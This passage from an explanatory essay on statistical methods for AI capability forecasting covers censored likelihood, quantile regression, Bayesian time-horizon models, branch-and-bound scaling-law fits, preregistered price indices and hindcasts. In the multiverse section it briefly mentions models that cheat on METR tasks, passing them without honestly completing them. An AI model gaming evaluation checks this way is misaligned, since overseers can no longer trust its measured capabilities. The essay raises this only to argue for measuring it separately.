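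In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The longer tasks should make the horizons of strong models depend less on the assumed shape of the curve. The open-ended tasks change what the test measures, because a computer could score nearly all the earlier tasks. A model's horizon could be shorter on the new suite simply because the suite contains more work that is hard for models. Joining the old and new series would need another comparison like Costa's, with more models and a wider range of ability.

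An index of many benchmarks can also be used to measure acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR used the company's own version of Epoch's index in a study of Anthropic published earlier that month. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

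## Methods that avoid the biases

Analysts often drop observations because their method can't use them. Least squares can't use a result known only to be below some limit, and a trend fitted to record-holders leaves out every model that didn't set a record. Other methods can use this information, but each adds assumptions that the analyst has to justify.

### Values known only to be below a limit

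In the first section's example, eight points had a slope of exactly 1. A filter removed the two points with y below 1, at x = 0 and x = 1, leaving six with a slope of 0.61. Suppose the analyst no longer has the two missing y values but knows their x values and that both y values were below 1. Statisticians call such observations censored.

Maximum likelihood can include them. Assume that the noise is normal with standard deviation s. The analyst looks for the a, b and s that make the data most probable, with these contributions:

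- kept point: φ((y − a − bx)/s)/s
- censored point: Φ((1 − a − bx)/s)

The term for each point with an exact value is the probability density at that value, and the term for each censored point is the probability of a value below 1. This probability grows as the line gets lower, so the two censored points pull down the left end of the line and make it steeper. The product of all eight terms is largest at a slope of 0.83.

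If the analyst doesn't know how many points are missing or where they were, the data are truncated. The analyst can correct for this by dividing the density of each kept point by its probability of passing the filter, 1 − Φ((1 − a − bx)/s).

| Method | Information used | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | All eight values | 1.00 |
| Least squares | Six kept values | 0.61 |
| Censored likelihood | Six values, and two known to be below 1 | 0.83 |
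| Truncated likelihood | Six values and the filter rule | 2.0 |

Neither likelihood gives the true slope, because both methods assume normal noise and the noise in this example is always +1 or −1. The censored fit puts the two missing values at about 0.03 and 0.37 on average, when they were −1 and 0. Repeating every point a thousand times wouldn't remove the error. With normal noise, both methods would approach the true slope as the sample grew. The truncated fit is much further off because it uses only the shape of the distribution above the limit to estimate everything below it. The number of excluded models and their release dates are therefore worth keeping, even when their scores are unusable.

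The censored likelihood suits the failed human attempts in METR's data. In the last section's example, two people finished a task in 4 and 9 hours and a third gave up after 12. The typical time was 6 hours without the third person and 7.6 if 12 hours counted as a finish. A censored fit treats the third person as needing more than 12 hours, which gives a typical time of 9.2 hours with the spread that METR estimates for individual attempts. This assumes that people who give up would eventually have finished, and that giving up is no further evidence of how long they would have needed. That assumption fails when someone quits because they realise they lack the skill.

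A trend fit could include a time horizon beyond the range of METR's tasks in the same way, as "above 16 hours". This would keep the strongest models in the fit without relying on an extrapolated figure such as 71 hours. It wouldn't help with models whose time horizons METR left unpublished for other reasons, because no limit is known for those values.

### The upper edge without record-holders

Quantile regression estimates a high percentile of scores using every model, not just the record-holders. The best score among equally good models keeps rising as more of them come out, but the 98th percentile stays 2.05 standard deviations above the mean if the errors are normally distributed.

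The method replaces squared errors with the pinball loss. For the 98th percentile, a score that is u above the curve adds 0.98u to the loss, and a score that is u below it adds 0.02u. Raising the curve by a small amount d lowers the loss by 0.98d for every model above the curve and raises it by 0.02d for every model below. These changes cancel when 2% of the models are above the curve.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, applied this to about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves. Most were versions of open-weight models that someone had trained further, for example to follow instructions. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted

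q = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz),

where q is the 98th percentile of the scores and z is the logarithm of the compute used to train the underlying base model. The constant y₀ lets the curve start above zero, so scores near chance can stay in the fit. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve reaches 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Zhang and colleagues chose a percentile instead of the maximum because unusually high or low scores were common in every model family.

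They also tested whether the curves stayed accurate for later models. They grouped models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curves to one period and checked them on the next, using only levels of compute that both periods covered. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, more new models scored above the curve than expected, so the upper edge had moved.

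This test is easier to pass than it seems. Even a curve far above every score would be only 2 points off, because 100% of models would be below it instead of the intended 98%. If only 96% were below it, the error would also be 2 points, but twice as many models as intended would score above the curve. The pinball loss is more informative because it penalises a curve that is too high. On new models, the curve's average pinball loss was 21% lower than that of a constant that ignored compute.

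The fitted curves may be somewhat high. About 2% of the later models, or nearly 50, should beat a correct curve on each benchmark, but on most benchmarks even the best of them stayed below the fitted curve. One possible cause is the smoothing that Zhang and colleagues applied to the pinball loss. With their settings, a model 2 points below the curve counts as about a quarter of a model above it, which pushes the curve up where many scores lie just beneath it.

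A percentile also depends on which models are in the sample. If developers doubled the number of models by adding only weak ones, the 98th percentile of the larger group would be the 96th percentile of the original one. It would fall from 2.05 to 1.75 standard deviations above the original mean, even though the best models hadn't changed. Models built on the same base model also tend to have similar scores, so 5,000 of them provide less information than 5,000 independent results. METR tests only a handful of leading models, too few for a 98th percentile to mean much.

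With enough models, an analyst can also estimate how the upper edge of performance changes with release date. Zhang and colleagues did this by adding time to their formula and using parameters instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the 98th percentile score rose from 3% to 94% on the MATH problems between the earliest and latest dates, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These trends in the best available performance don't depend on who held the record, but better training and preparation for the test could both contribute to them.

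Evaluating thousands of models is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also developed a way to choose a subset. It picks models by compute and size without using their scores, which avoids selecting on the outcome. The curves were almost the same with about 20% of the evaluation budget.

### Estimating tasks, models and the trend together

METR's two-step fit ignores how uncertain each model's horizon is when it estimates the trend. A one-stage model estimates everything at once, as economists do when they model a trend and a cycle together. The Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data mentioned in the last section combines three parts:

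- The probability that model m succeeds at task i is σ(aᵢ(θₘ − dᵢ)), where θ is the model's ability, d is the task's difficulty and a measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones.
- Difficulty is dᵢ = c + k·ln tᵢ + uᵢ, where t is the human time and u allows tasks of the same length to differ.
- Ability is θₘ = f(release date) + vₘ, where f is the trend and v allows models released on the same day to differ.

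This method gives models with few or ambiguous results less influence on the trend. It also counts failures differently, because the other models' results show whether a task is unusually hard for its length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

The reanalysis tried four shapes for the trend f: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, each with a Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual results) of 0.067. But the curve that levels off almost never reaches a time horizon of one month, while the other three all reach it eventually. Using the same data more efficiently therefore doesn't settle which trend to extrapolate.

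The equal fit isn't surprising, because each model has its own v. Such tests usually leave out one result at a time and predict it from the rest. A model's other results determine its ability quite well, so the shape of f hardly affects the prediction. Leaving out all the results of the newest models would be a harder test, although with so few new models it might not be decisive either.

The assumptions matter even more for 80% horizons. The reanalysis estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task. The second estimate is smaller because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR's published figure was about 15 minutes.

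The spread in difficulty alone can't explain a gap that wide. If every task had the same a, a standard deviation of 4.7x would separate the two horizons by a factor of at most 3.7, but they differ by a factor of 26. Differences in a between tasks may explain some of the rest. A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian model, also for randomly chosen tasks, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. That model treats tasks with measured human times separately from those with only estimated times, so errors in the estimates don't appear as differences in difficulty. The first one-stage model therefore gives shorter horizons than METR's simpler method and the second gives longer ones, and having more parts doesn't automatically make either model better.

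### Every fit that is nearly as good

Different curves, or the same curve with different constants, can fit the same data equally well. As described in the first section, Mlodozeniec and Frei found scaling laws that fit published training runs at least as well as the standard fit, but whose extrapolations differ by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

Part of this range comes from poor optimisation. The further the standard search stops from the best fit, the more laws fit the data at least as well as the one it found. Starting the search from more points usually narrowed the range, but not always. On the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125. The full ranges may also be wider than reported, because Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for the most extreme laws with a local search that could have missed some.

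To separate the two problems, they used branch and bound, a method that can prove how close a fit is to the best one. They first rewrote the loss formula. With one input, such as compute, it becomes

L = E + C·r^s,

where s is the logarithm of a run's compute relative to the smallest run, C is the reducible loss of the smallest run and r is e^(−α). The predicted loss at any run in the data now rises whenever E, C or r rises. If the analyst gives each constant a range, the lowest and highest possible predictions come from setting all three to their lowest or highest values.

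Suppose E is between 1.6 and 1.8, C between 1.0 and 1.2, and r between 0.70 and 0.75. For a run with 100 times the smallest run's compute, the prediction must be between 1.79 and 2.12. If the observed loss is 2.30, every law in this box is at least 8% too low. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. For each box of constants, it adds up these unavoidable errors over all runs. No law in the box can fit better than that.
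2. It discards the box if a law found elsewhere already fits better than this limit.
3. Otherwise, it splits the box in two and calculates a tighter limit for each half.
4. It stops when the best law found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining limit.

A similar search finds the highest and lowest loss that any nearly optimal law predicts at a larger scale. Mlodozeniec and Frei tried this on artificial data and kept only laws whose fitting error was within 1% of the minimum. Two of these laws still differed by a factor of 75 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Better optimisation alone would not have removed that ambiguity. The result shows that a nearly perfect fit doesn't rule out such ambiguity, but one artificial dataset can't show how common it is.

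The guarantee covers only the formula and the ranges of constants that the analyst chose. The search can also be slow. In the worst case, halving the tolerance with five constants makes it take 32 times as long, although discarding boxes early usually avoids most of that work. Mapping every nearly optimal law was practical only with fairly loose tolerances, which is one reason to calculate the range of a single prediction instead.

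The statistical meaning of a 1% tolerance also depends on the number of runs. If the errors are roughly normal, a 95% interval for one prediction includes laws whose total squared error is up to about 1.6% above the minimum with 240 runs, but up to 14% above with 30. A 1% tolerance would therefore understate the uncertainty in a small study. Analysts should probably choose the tolerance based on the number of runs and report the range of predictions along with the best fit. This applies to any fitting method that returns a single law, including variable projection and minimizing a Huber loss, because the single law leaves out the others that fit almost as well.

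### Rules fixed in advance

Even with better estimators, analysts still have many choices to make and can easily favor the ones that give the answer they expect. Writing down the rules before seeing the results limits this bias. Zhu (2026) did so in *The Price of Intelligence* for a price index of AI services, which has the same data-preparation problems as a capability trend.

Zhu collected posted prices for AI models, estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, and fitted

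ln p = α + βθ + δₜ,

where p is the price, θ is the model's capability and δₜ is a constant for each month. A fall in δ is a fall in the price of a given level of capability. Zhu fitted this formula to rolling windows of several months and joined the latest monthly change from each. One version of the index uses the price per token, and the other multiplies it by the number of tokens a model needs to complete a benchmark task. The two can diverge because reasoning models use many more tokens.

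The data for the second version covered only 17 months. To compare the two versions, Zhu had set a rule to use the longest window that left at least 12 monthly values in common, which was seven months. With that window, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, while the price per task rose by about 60% a year. With a 13-month window, the price per task instead fell faster than the price per token, but that window left only five monthly changes, too few under the rule.

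The rule stopped Zhu from choosing a window by its result, but the series was still short. The interval for the price per task ran from a fall of 36% a year to a fourfold rise, and a reader who saw only the seven-month window would have missed how fragile the comparison was. In a November 2026 revision, Zhu withdrew the finding because every interval for the price per task included zero.

The revision also shows that a fixed rule can be wrong. Zhu took prices up to July 2026 from archived web pages and August prices from live pages. Only 9 of July's 295 listings continued into August under the same identifier, so almost the entire sample had been replaced. Zhu had fixed a rule for deciding whether newly observed models were distorting that month. The rule would have kept August in the index, but Zhu overruled it after inspecting the data.

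With August included, the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, and without it by 0.51. For one month to make that difference, the price would have had to fall by about a third in that month. Yet the median price change was zero among the 203 models with a price in both months. The August fall therefore came mostly from the change of source, and Zhu was right to leave it out. Because the paper reports the rule's result and both estimates, readers can check whether the decision was justified or merely convenient. They couldn't have done so if Zhu had replaced the rule without saying so.

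### Results under every defensible rule

When several choices are reasonable, the analyst can run a multiverse analysis, which means trying every combination of them and reporting all the results. For METR's trend, three start dates, three ways to treat cheating, two sets of tasks and four success curves would already give 72 estimates of the doubling time.

Running every combination of choices can show effects that changing one choice at a time would miss. Zhu tested two choices together. The first was whether to exclude six benchmarks on which models from different years scored differently than their estimated capability would predict, perhaps because some models' training data included the questions. The second was whether to use each model's best capability estimate or repeated random draws that reflect the estimate's uncertainty. The table gives the yearly fall in the quality-adjusted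 price, in log points.

| Treatment of capability | All benchmarks | Without the six flagged benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Random draws | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Excluding the benchmarks lowers the rate by 0.51 with best estimates, but by only 0.17 with random draws. Testing the exclusion under just one treatment would therefore give a misleading idea of how much it matters. The draws probably reduce the rate because they add noise to the predictor, which weakens the estimated link between capability and price.

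Zhu's first version also shows why these checks should use the final estimate. Excluding the six benchmarks hardly changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two sets of capability estimates. But it did change the distances between models, and the price index depends on those as well as the order. A capability trend also depends on the distances, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that the growth rate is stable.

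In 13 of Zhu's 15 preregistered specifications, the quality-adjusted price fell faster than the price of the same models over time. That 87% is not the probability that the conclusion is true, because the specifications share most of their data and nothing makes them equally plausible. A 25-month window gives a small price rise instead of a fall, but its index starts in January 2026, a year later than the 13-month version, so part of the disagreement comes from measuring different months.

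The results of a multiverse analysis are better grouped first by the quantity they estimate. For example, METR's doubling times for models that complete tasks honestly and for models that merely pass them belong in separate groups. The spread within a group then shows how much the estimate depends on the method, and the difference between groups shows how much it depends on the quantity being estimated. The analysis also shouldn't include a rule that the analyst knows to be biased, such as dropping all scores below chance before fitting a slope, because that would widen the range of results without adding a credible one.

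### Hindcasts on data as they stood

For a hindcast to be a fair test of a forecasting rule, cutting off the final series at an earlier date isn't enough. The analyst has to repeat every step at each forecast date:

1. Select and filter the models using only the results available by then.
2. Re-estimate benchmark difficulties, capability scores and any trend from those results.
3. Fit only curves that someone could reasonably have proposed at the time.
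4. Compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a straight line, using an error measure and forecast length chosen beforehand.

A hindcast should also use the versions of the data that were available at the time of the forecast. In December 2025, METR's older test gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4.8 hours, and the trend since 2023 had a doubling time of 165 days. These figures imply a horizon of about 22 hours a year later. The January 2026 revision, which a forecaster in December 2025 could not have used, raised the horizon to 5.3 hours and shortened the doubling time to 131 days. The revised figures imply 37 hours after the same year.

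Preserving old data makes hindcasts possible. Zhu's price records include the address and capture time of each source page, so another researcher could reconstruct the prices known in a given month. The capability scores are harder to use this way because Zhu estimated them once, from results collected up to August 2026. A hindcast for 2025 would need new scores estimated only from benchmark results that existed then.

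Even a careful hindcast provides less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. An analyst who makes a new six-month forecast every day for two years has hundreds of forecasts, but only four non-overlapping six-month periods. If one new kind of model raises scores in the middle of those two years, most of the forecasts may succeed or fail together.
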